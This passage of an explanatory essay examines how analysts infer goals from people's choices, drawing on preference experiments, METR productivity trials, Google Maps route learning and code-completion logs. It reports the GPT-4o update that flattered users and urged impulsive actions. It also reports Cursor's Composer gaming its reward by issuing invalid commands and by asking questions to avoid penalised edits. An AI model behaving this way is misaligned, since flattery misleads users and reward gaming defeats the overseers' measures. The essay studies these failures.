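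The researchers scored each person with Afriat's measure, on which 1 is perfect consistency. The average was 0.881, which corresponds to wasting about 12 per cent of the budget. Older participants scored about 5 percentage points lower than young ones, and low-income participants about 3 points lower than high-income ones.

Choi and colleagues compared consistency scores from the experiment with wealth in 517 households, scoring the member who handled the finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 per cent more household wealth, and the figure changed little when they adjusted for past income and other likely causes. They conclude that consistency reflects a general ability to make good decisions.

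That may be right on average, but a person can score perfectly and still choose badly. Suppose a participant always puts everything into account X. Her choices maximise her points in X, so they satisfy every axiom. In one decision she could have had 50 points in X or 100 in Y. Since the computer is equally likely to pick either account, she took an even chance of €12.50 instead of an even chance of €25. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 almost always put everything into the same account.

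Choi and colleagues found a way to detect such choices. The two accounts are interchangeable, so someone who cares only about money should choose the mirror image if the exchange rate is reversed. The researchers therefore added the mirror image of each decision to the data and scored everyone again. In the new data, the participant above takes 50 points in X when she could have had 100 in Y, and 50 points in Y when she could have had 100 in X. In each decision, the bundle she took in the other one would have cost half her budget, so her score on these two decisions drops from 1 to 0.5. The average score for all participants fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

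The second score is closer to a test of whether choices serve a goal, but it depends on two things the choices don't show. The researchers knew that the accounts were equally likely to pay because they had built the experiment, and they assumed that everyone preferred more money to less. Someone analyzing an adoption log usually has no comparable information. Choi and colleagues also warn that a person may handle a complicated problem by following a simple rule, which makes her choices consistent with a ranking that isn't really hers.

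### Inconsistent answers and stable preferences

Inconsistency is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but, when asked what each bet was worth to them, put a higher price on the riskier one. Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences and form them as they answer. Some economists concluded that one of the two methods, choosing or pricing, gives biased measurements.

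O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that neither conclusion follows directly. Suppose that everyone in a group values a lottery at €16. Researchers ask half of them to choose between the lottery and a guaranteed €14, and ask the rest what the lottery is worth. Both answers contain random error that follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of €4 for choices and €1 for valuations. The error leads 31 per cent of the first half to take the €14, but only 2 per cent of the second half to value the lottery below €14. People seem much more cautious when they choose than when they state a value, although they all have the same preference.

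If errors are equally likely in either direction, stable preferences imply only that each person's two probabilities of favouring the safer option are both above one half or both below it. Groups are harder to test because people differ both in what they like and in how noisily they answer. Without further assumptions, stable preferences are compatible with three quarters of all possible pairs of group percentages. Even under the strongest assumptions that O'Donoghue and colleagues consider, stable preferences are compatible with half of those pairs.

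The researchers then reanalysed 323 experiments from earlier studies and 424 newer ones in which the same people made choices and stated valuations. In 70 to 80 per cent of the experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing than when stating valuations, as the earlier literature would predict. But under the strongest assumptions, only 20 per cent of the older experiments and 12 per cent of the newer ones were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

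The results changed when O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to that person's own valuations. They sorted the newer data into 84 groups and, assuming that both tastes and errors follow bell curves, rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in about 80 per cent of them. People were more cautious when choosing in roughly half of the groups and more cautious when stating values in the other half, so an analyst could not correct for a single general bias. The rejections might also mean that the bell-curve assumption was wrong. Comparing percentages for whole groups is evidently a weak test, but the stronger test depends on a model of the errors.

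Suppose a company finds that its users adopt short proofs but give higher ratings to constructive ones. The users may not have stable tastes, or they may rate more carefully than they adopt. The company cannot determine the users' goals from either measure, so it needs some further reason to trust one before using it to correct the other.

### Goals that the experimenter assigns

If experimenters give people a goal, they can compare the people's choices with a known right answer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using a simple computer game about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each step costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and some squares contain a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. The researchers taught people these values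 through instructions and practice rounds, and told them to maximise the van's earnings. Each person then watched 40 to 50 pairs of short clips of the van and said which clip in each pair they preferred. The final data contain 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The question was which model of how people choose would let an analyst infer the dollar values from the preferences. Most earlier research assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how well the van is driven. They measure this by regret, which here means the best return available at the start of the clip minus the sum of the rewards during the clip and the best return still available at its end.

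Suppose the van is five steps from its destination on a road that costs $1 a step. Its best possible return is $46, from paying for four steps and then earning $50. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and the other, two steps away.

| | Towards the destination | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best return still available at the end | 48 | 44 |
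| Regret | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 | 46 − (−2 + 44) = 4 |

A person who judges the clips by total reward has no reason to prefer either one. Under the regret model with the usual logit noise, a person has a 98 per cent chance of preferring the clip in which the van is heading the right way.

The regret model predicted people's answers better, but by less than the example suggests. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the model that adds up rewards and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answers people actually gave, so even the regret model left most of the variation unexplained.

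The regret model also did better at recovering the assigned goal. Knox and colleagues inferred dollar values from the preferences, computed the best driving policy for those values, and scored that policy using the true values. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly perfect driving, though the policy from the regret model usually earned slightly more. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to nearly perfect driving more often. The comparison favored the older model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences purely to help it. Without that batch, the older model led to worse driving than choosing every move at random.

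The older model has trouble partly because different rewards can predict the same preferences. The two clips in a pair have the same length, so adding $2 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But if that turns a $1 cost per step into a $1 gain, the van should drive around forever instead of hurrying to its destination. Comparisons with an empty clip would distinguish these rewards, as in the theorems about fragments, but nobody was asked to make any. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to identify the best policies.

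People's choices can therefore reveal a goal quite accurately, from a modest amount of data, when an analyst has a good model of how they choose. The conditions were favourable, because the analyst knew where every move would lead and which features could carry a reward, and only had to find the weights. The researchers also dropped participants who failed a test of understanding or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This was sensible, because these people had probably misunderstood the game, but it meant using the known goal to decide whose choices to count. The researchers also knew only what goal they had given participants, some of whom may have mainly wanted to finish quickly.

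An adoption is more like a clip with a single step. Under the model that adds up rewards, it then indicates how much the person values the output itself, while under the regret model it indicates where she thinks the output will lead. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose according to the regret model but an analyst assumes they add up rewards. The analyst then mistakes an action's advantage for its reward. The advantage is the action's value minus the value of the best action available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others.

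This mistake is harmless while nothing changes, because a solver that maximises the advantage will pick the best action. For the mathematician who values only the use of a proof, adopting one was worth 9 and writing her own was worth 6, so the advantages are 0 and −3. She switched to writing her own when the company withdrew half of adopted proofs, but a solver that had stored 0 and −3 as her rewards would keep adopting proofs on her behalf.

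Knox and colleagues suspected that training, or the wording of the question, could influence whether people judge outcomes or decisions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up this idea to try to make people's answers fit the model the analyst assumed. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training AI systems on people's comparisons.) This is practical for a company that hires people to compare outputs, but less useful for an adoption log, whose users have not been trained in how to choose and have their own work to do.

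### Developers who accepted code that slowed them down

The mathematician wants a proof for some purpose, and in principle somebody could check whether the proofs she adopts serve it. A trial with professional programmers made a similar check. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities of AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

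| Effect of allowing AI on the time a task took | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The measured slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, but it is far from what the developers believed. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they misjudged how AI affected the time taken.

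The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to AI code. They were not required to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, but they used it on about five in six of those for which the researchers had labelled screen recordings. An analyst who had only a record of these choices would see experts who rejected most suggestions, accepted some and kept using the AI, and would naturally conclude that it helped them get their work done.

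Becker and colleagues point out that developers who wanted to be as productive as possible, and who saw that AI was slowing them down, would have stopped using it. The developers may have wanted to finish sooner and wrongly believed that AI helped. But some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. If a task takes 19 per cent longer with AI, using AI is still the better choice for someone who wants to save effort and finds each minute more than about 16 per cent less tiring, because 1.19 × 0.84 ≈ 1. The researchers paid the developers $150 an hour, so they lost no money by taking longer.

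| | Wants to finish sooner and overestimates the AI | Wants to spend less effort |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI when allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts some suggestions and rejects others | Yes | Yes |
| Learns that AI makes her slower | Stops using it | Continues |
| Can switch to a tool that is faster but more tiring | Switches | Declines |

The log covers only the first two kinds of behaviour in the table, where the explanations predict the same behaviour. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism among the likely causes of the slowdown and call the evidence on effort unclear. They have strong evidence that the developers held a false belief, but it is harder to establish that the developers used AI because of it, since a developer can overestimate her speed and still use AI mainly because it is pleasant. Both motives could be present in the same person, and a solver should respond to them differently.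 It should tell a developer who uses AI to save time which tasks to do by hand, but one who uses it because it is pleasant might reasonably ignore that advice.

Speed may not have been the right measure of success either. On the tasks with AI, developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected the task to take. The extra code might be padding, or it might be work they thought worth doing. The trial measured time very carefully, but counting the extra time as a loss means assuming that the developers wanted to save it.

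The slowdown was found with early-2025 tools, among experts working on large projects they knew well. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time for the ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less for the 47 new developers (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how large.

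Developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers presumably expected AI to help a great deal with most of the missing tasks, which is why METR believes its estimates are too low.

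Developers' refusals to do paid work without AI have the same two possible explanations as their adoption of its code, although refusing paid work seems a clearer sign of what people want than accepting a line of code. One developer avoided submitting tasks that he expected to take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking a taxi, which could be a complaint about time or about effort. In the first trial, developers were confident about their speed but wrong. They may well have been right by early 2026, but their choices would have looked much the same either way.

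### Asking people what they want

The easiest way to learn someone's goal is to ask. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about the posts they were shown. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes and shares. The researchers compared the posts it selected with those that users would have seen if the newest had come first.

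The algorithm showed users more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected for them. An adoption log also records engagement, so a solver trained to maximise adoptions may produce outputs that people often take up but would not say they want.

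The study does not show that the clicks were mistakes. Someone may click on an angry post because she wants to know what her opponents think, even if knowing it makes her feel worse. Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. Users would see less anger and hostility, but the change might reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly hear from their own side. The posts would then match the preferences a user stated but leave her less well informed, even if she also wants to be well informed.

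People do not always mean to choose what would make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones described pairs of options to survey respondents, such as a well-paid job that left less time for sleep and a worse-paid job that left more. Respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers usually matched, but the differences were systematic. Even after the researchers accounted for predicted happiness, respondents' choices also depended on factors such as their sense of purpose, control over their lives and social status.

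Some of those choices were errors if the goal is happiness, but they may not have been if the goal also includes purpose and status. The survey cannot show which interpretation is right, because both answers are about imagined situations, and deciding which answer expresses a person's goal requires a normative assumption.

People can also be wrong about the facts behind their answers. The developers who said that AI had made them 20 per cent faster presumably believed it. METR (2026) had the same problem when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI tripled the speed of their work, but when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made the work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents also gave noticeably different answers to two of those questions that were meant to have equivalent answers. METR's own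 staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Seven respondents claimed that, by two or more of the measures, AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

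The gap between speed and value can also mislead analysts who infer goals from adoption logs. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken her far longer, but it is not very important to her project, and without AI she might not have built it at all. A log would contain many such adoptions, because people ask for more of whatever a solver makes quick to produce. An analyst who inferred goals from how often people adopted each kind of output could easily conclude that dashboards are very important to the researcher.

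METR also asked respondents how much money they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29 per cent of their salary. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because some people named more than their estimated wage, and partly because an employee's extra output mostly benefits her employer. For a future survey, METR suggests taking the tools away from some respondents for a month. People would then have a reason to answer carefully, and their answers would be closer to real choices. The answers would still depend on people's beliefs, since a developer who wrongly thinks AI makes her faster would also pay to keep it.

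## What records from deployed products have been used to infer

Companies have used logs of people's choices to recommend routes, suggest code and train chat assistants. They have mostly measured success by how well they predicted those choices, or by how often people accepted what the product offered. Experimenters can assign people a goal or time their work, but a company usually has only its logs. These may cover hundreds of millions of choices, however, and the company can change the product and see how the choices change.

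### Routes in Google Maps

The largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) used trips that people made over two weeks with the app's navigation switched on, with 110 million for training and another 10 million for evaluation. In its model, each stretch of road is a state, each turn is an action, and each step carries a penalty until the traveller arrives. The app can then recommend the route with the lowest total penalty.

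The cost has two parts. A neural network computes the first from features of the road, such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. The second is a separate number for each stretch of road, which accounts for anything the features miss. Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are in the second part.

A recommendation counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route exactly. The researchers compared the learnt costs with a hand-tuned rule that picks the fastest route after adding penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The rule matched 42.8 per cent of car trips worldwide and the learnt costs matched 49.6 per cent, so the reported relative gain of 16 per cent is about 7 percentage points. For mopeds and scooters, tested only in selected cities, the share rose from about 45 to 56 per cent, a relative gain of 24 per cent.

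Preferences are easier to infer from these trips than from most adoption logs. Travellers had told the app where they were going, so their main goal was known and only their trade-offs along the way had to be inferred. The map shows where every turn leads and which other routes existed. The same roads also appear in many trips to different destinations, so road preferences learnt from some journeys can predict journeys that are not in the data. Logs from a solver that writes a new proof for each query rarely have any of these advantages.

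Barnes and colleagues considered a simpler design that would choose only among the five or so routes Maps already proposes. They rejected it because people often took a route that was not among them. An adoption log has the same limitation, since it shows which of the solver's outputs the mathematician took but not the proof she would have preferred to all of them.

The trip records also don't distinguish drivers who preferred a route from those who simply followed the directions the app was giving them. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor location data or unusual length, but these filters would not remove trips by drivers who were only following directions.

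The learnt costs are also hard to read as preferences. In nine test cities, the neural network alone matched 46.3 per cent of car trips, the separate numbers for each road matched 49.3 per cent, and the two together matched 50.3 per cent. The separate numbers alone were therefore almost as accurate as the full model, but they show only whether people use a road more or less than expected, not why. When the researchers looked at some of the largest, they found mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the model gave the road a very high cost. Drivers used it anyway, and training added a large bonus to cancel the cost. The bonus improves predictions by correcting for the map's mistake, and doesn't reflect what drivers like. If Google fixed the map and kept the bonus, the app might send people down that road too often.

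The researchers also compared three assumptions about how drivers choose. Under the first, a driver judges each turn by the best route that follows it. Under the second, she judges it by all the routes that follow. Under the third, she considers all routes for the next few steps and only the best one after that. With the same kind of reward, the three assumptions matched 49.9, 50.1 and 50.3 per cent of car trips. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to trust one assumption, or the rewards inferred with it, over the others.

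The project clearly succeeded at predicting travellers' routes, including for new journeys over known roads. It did not test whether travellers would rank the recommended routes above the ones they took. Its closest test of goals in a new situation was to apply rewards learnt in one region to another, where accuracy fell. Barnes and colleagues attribute the drop to local preferences, though regional differences in the roads or in the map's errors could also explain it. They acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users prefer.

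### Code that programmers accept

A code completion tool shows suggested code in grey next to the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. The log records what the tool suggested and whether the programmer accepted it. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), programmers accept about 30 per cent of suggestions from JetBrains, a maker of programming software. The figure for GitHub Copilot in 2022 was 27.5 per cent.

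GitHub first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves the programmer almost nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains its completion model directly on accepted and rejected suggestions. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

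0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should show a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things. Cursor needs only one and a half to two hours to release an updated model and collect the data for the next round of training.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher than before. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions would have hardly changed if people used the editor as much as before. The gain seems to have come mainly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps users, because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but withholding them requires only a good estimate of whether someone will press Tab.

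An estimate of whether a developer will accept a code suggestion can come from facts that have little to do with the developer's goals. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe an early Copilot filter that used 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes another company's filter, whose features include the number of lines of code before the suggestion.

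Acceptance can also change when neither the suggestions nor the users' goals have changed. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google tool that suggests corrections to code a programmer has just pasted. At first, a suggestion disappeared as soon as the programmer moved the cursor or scrolled away. When Google kept each suggestion on the screen for at least two seconds, the acceptance rate rose by 30.4 per cent. The rate also rose over time with the same model, as programmers began to accept imperfect suggestions and fix them by hand. An analyst who treated acceptance as approval would wrongly conclude that the suggestions had improved.

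Some people accept suggestions without reading them carefully. In a classroom experiment, *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave 55 programming students a completion tool that sometimes made deliberately wrong suggestions, such as counting down when the program needed to count up. Students who accepted suggestions with Tab more often also accepted more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73), partly because a student who accepts everything will accept every wrong suggestion. How often students accepted with Tab was also almost unrelated to how many tests their finished programs passed (−0.10), so it was a poor guide to whether the tool had helped them finish the task.

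### Whether accepted code lasts

One remedy is to check later whether people kept what they accepted. At Google, 54 per cent of the characters added by ordinary code completion are still there after 30 minutes, as are 58 per cent of those added by Smart Paste. GitHub now optimises for accepted characters that stay in the code as well as for acceptance, and reports a 20 per cent increase in these retained characters. Checking retention filters out accidental acceptances and quick changes of mind. But people who change a suggestion after accepting it do not necessarily regret accepting it, because they may have intended to edit it.

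Code survival is harder to interpret over longer periods. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) follows 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 sets of changes that 215 open-source projects had accepted. Earlier studies disagreed about whether code from AI agents lasts as long as human code, so Rahman and colleagues analysed the same lines in 88 ways. Almost none of these analyses found that code from developer-supervised agents (mostly Copilot) was modified sooner than human code.

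For Devin, an autonomous agent, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that Devin's code was modified sooner. Only 3 did once the researchers allowed for the fact that lines in the same project often change together, no more than after shuffling the labels at random. When they compared code within the same project, they found no difference in any analysis.

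Modifications may also have little to do with code quality. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study of code from the same projects, found that a file's size and recent changes predicted modifications better than the text of the code did. Rahman and colleagues also cite a finding by Sawada and colleagues that people most often modify AI-generated files to extend their features, which suggests the files are in use. Other code may go unmodified for years because nobody has opened the file.

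To infer approval from survival, an analyst therefore needs to model how people edit as well as how they choose. Asking programmers how they edit may not give an accurate answer. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), AI users' deletions grew by about 102 a month, compared with 7.6 for other programmers, but half of the people surveyed thought AI had not changed how often they edited their code. METR's first trial also showed that developers may keep using a tool that slows them down.

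Completion data have been very useful for predicting acceptance. Survival data give some information about which suggestions people would rank higher, but they do not show what a programmer would want from a different kind of tool.

### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

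OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. An update that made one model more sycophantic had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report how much of the increase came from the ratings alone.

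Before the release, the update did well on the usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

If a thumbs-up meant "this helped me", the update was an improvement. If it meant "this pleased me", the ratings gave little reason to think so. The ratings fit both explanations. Suppose the mathematician asks a chat assistant to comment on a draft proof that contains a gap she has not noticed:

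| The assistant's reply | Her rating if she rewards help | Her rating if she rewards pleasant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the gap tactfully | Up | Up |
| Praises the proof and misses the gap | Up, because she thinks the proof is fine | Up |
| Points out the gap bluntly | Up | Down |

Only her rating of the blunt reply distinguishes the two explanations. Her praise for a faulty proof would do so only if she rated the proof again after a referee had found the gap. But if some users give blunt replies low ratings, training on those ratings makes blunt replies rarer, and the record gradually loses the cases that could distinguish the explanations.

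The expert testers had a different standard because they knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the Spec supplied a normative assumption that the ratings could not. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with mistakes that users eventually discover, but not with those they never notice, such as a gap in a proof, because those users will stay satisfied.

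Companies can also infer approval from what users do after receiving an output, without asking for ratings. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, an AI agent that edits code on request, on users' responses. In a comparison with the previous version, 2.28 per cent more of the new version's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also 10.3 per cent faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

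Composer also learnt to raise its reward in ways that did not serve users better. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learnt to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learnt to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

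Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The first claim is plausible for failures that users notice, such as a broken command, but less convincing for flattery, since the users who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it. The second is true by definition, but we can't tell from a log of users' reactions whether the reward captures what they want.

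### How to test whether a goal has been identified

Barnes and colleagues evaluated their models on held-out trips from the same two-week period, and mostly the same roads, as their training data. Such a test can rule out explanations that predict badly. For example, the route the app estimated to be fastest matched only 38.9 per cent of car trips worldwide, which is evidence that people care about more than estimated travel time. But the test can't distinguish between observationally equivalent explanations, because they make the same predictions about all data of this kind.

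For example, any set of road costs can be turned into a second version by subtracting 5 from the cost of every step into the town centre and adding 5 to the cost of every step out of it. For a given start and destination, this changes the total cost of every route by the same amount, so both versions recommend the same routes. They differ only in what they imply about where people would like to end up. Compared with the first, the second version implies that people would accept up to 5 more in travel costs to reach a shop in the centre than an identical shop outside it. Trips with a fixed destination cannot test this, but letting people choose between the two shops would.

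A company that wanted to know whether it had identified people's goals could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the inferred goals and stop training on new choices.
2. Choose a change in people's circumstances for which the rival explanations predict different behaviour.
3. Make sure people know about the change.
4. Compare their choices with the predictions, and with those of a model that only imitates past behaviour.

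The first step matters because a product that retrains every few hours can soon adapt to new behaviour without inferring goals. The change should also have no close precedent in the data, because otherwise the imitating model might predict its effects just as well.

Suppose Maps estimates 10 minutes for a narrow back road and 12 minutes for a main road, yet drivers take the main road. Training adds a penalty of more than 2 minutes to the back road. Drivers may dislike narrow roads, or they may know about a level crossing that makes the back road take 14 minutes. The penalty fits the recorded trips equally well either way. If the council widens the back road but leaves the crossing as it is, drivers should switch to it only if they had been avoiding the narrowness.

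In a similar test for a chat assistant, researchers would tell users about errors that earlier replies had missed, then let them choose between an assistant that looks for errors and one that mostly gives praise. Users should choose the first if they had been rewarding replies they believed were helpful, but many should still choose the second if they mainly wanted to be pleased. The result would not reveal the rest of their goals, because other explanations may predict the same choice here but a different one next time.

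## What a solver could reconstruct with and without prior knowledge of people

Suppose users of a mathematical solver make 1,000 choices, each among four proofs of a statement they asked about. A choice among four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so the record carries at most 2,000 bits. It will usually carry fewer. If users take the shortest proof 70 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly among the other three, each choice carries about 1.36 bits on average, and some of that reflects haste or chance.

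Even so, this is more than enough to describe a taste. If proofs are scored on 20 features, such as length, and each feature gets one of five weights, from strong dislike to strong liking, there are about 95 trillion possible tastes. Singling out one takes at most 47 bits. The solver may still fail to find the right one, because the bits help only if competing explanations predict different choices.

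### Why more choices may not help

Suppose one explanation implies that users choose the shortest proof 70 per cent of the time, and another implies 65 per cent. If the first is right, 1,000 choices will typically favour it by about 280 to 1. If both imply 70 per cent, the choices do not change the odds between them.

Many cases lie between these extremes. Short proofs are often short because they rely on lemmas already in the library, so a taste for brevity and a taste for familiar lemmas lead to similar choices. Let *r* be the correlation between the two features across the proofs on offer. If preferences are weak, *n* choices measure the taste for brevity about as precisely as *n*(1 − *r*²) choices would if the features varied independently:

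| Correlation between brevity and familiar lemmas | What 1,000 choices are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 choices |
| 0.9 | 190 choices |
| 0.99 | 20 choices |
| 1 | 0 choices |

At a correlation of 0.99, a tenfold longer record would help a good deal. At 1, it would still be worth nothing.

Wider goals, such as what the theorem is for, are harder to recover than tastes. All four proofs on a menu prove the same theorem. Suppose the theorem is worth *g* to a user because of what she will do with it, and proof *i* has a further value *u*ᵢ because of its style. With noise of 1, the logit formula gives the probability that she takes proof *i* as

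exp(*g* + *u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*g* + *u*ⱼ) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ).

The purpose cancels out, so the 1,000 choices carry no information about *g*. A purpose affects the choices only if it makes one proof more useful than another, for example when someone needs a constructive proof to turn into a program.

### Three solvers with the same 1,000 choices

What a solver can reconstruct also depends on what it receives along with the choices and whether it has trained on human writing. A formal-only solver receives the proofs, written in a language that a proof checker can read, with the adopted ones marked. A full-log solver also receives the queries, the users' identities and the order of events, but has not trained on human writing. A text-trained solver receives the same log and has trained on human writing.

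| Solver | What it could predict | What it could narrow down | What would stay tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal-only | Which of four new proofs an average user will adopt | Average tastes in length, lemmas and methods | Liking short proofs and being able to follow only short ones |
| Full-log | The next adoption of each frequent user, and perhaps her next query | Individual tastes, and which theorem a lemma is for | Different reasons for wanting the theorem |
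| Text-trained | The same, from fewer choices, and something about new users | Likely purposes outside mathematics | Any purposes that would lead her to write the same queries and make the same choices |

One part of this table is derived, which is that explanations stay tied if they give the same probability to everything the solver receives. The claim that the explanations in the last column often do this is a judgement, and so are the other two columns.

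The formal-only solver can measure a proof's length, check whether it is constructive, and count how often its lemmas appear in the library. If such a feature varies independently and has a standard deviation of 1 within each menu, 1,000 choices are enough to estimate its average weight to within about 0.03. That is precise enough for good predictions as long as the menus stay similar. But the solver cannot tell what mixture of tastes its users have, since different mixtures can produce the same pooled frequencies. It also has no grounds for thinking that people usually choose what they want.

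User identities let the full-log solver estimate each person's weight separately, but from less data. If 50 users make 20 choices each, each estimate is uncertain by about 0.22, so the solver would do better to combine each user's choices with the average across users.

The order of events can reveal goals that tastes do not. Suppose a mathematician adopts a proof of a lemma on Monday and on Thursday asks for a theorem whose proof uses it. The solver could reasonably infer that she wanted the lemma for the theorem, although she may have thought of the theorem only after reading the lemma. Either way, the solver has learned about one of her goals from mathematics alone.

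The chain stops at her last query. If the theorem limits the error of a method for reconstructing medical scans, she may want to build a better scanner, finish a doctorate or refute a rival, but the full-log solver has no concept of any of these. If her query mentions a lecture, the solver can learn that people whose queries contain that word tend to adopt short proofs. But the word is only a label to the solver, which could not work out that the audience has to follow the argument.

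The text-trained solver could use that fact before the mathematician had made any choices. It could also consider explanations that the other solvers would never generate, such as a co-author's request or a misread step. But if these explanations fit the record equally well, any preference among them has to come from its training text.

### What human text supplies

People write a lot about what they want, why they want it and how they went wrong. For example, a referee might complain that a proof is unreadable, or a student might admit to misreading the second step. A solver could use such writing to get the normative assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply.

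Some evidence suggests that people share such assumptions from an early age. *The Child as Econometrician* compares children's judgements about other people's preferences with the predictions of a model adapted from econometrics, which uses simple assumptions about how preferences relate to choices. The predictions agree with the children's judgements in a range of experiments. Adults presumably rely on similar assumptions when they write about one another, and a language model may learn them from that writing.

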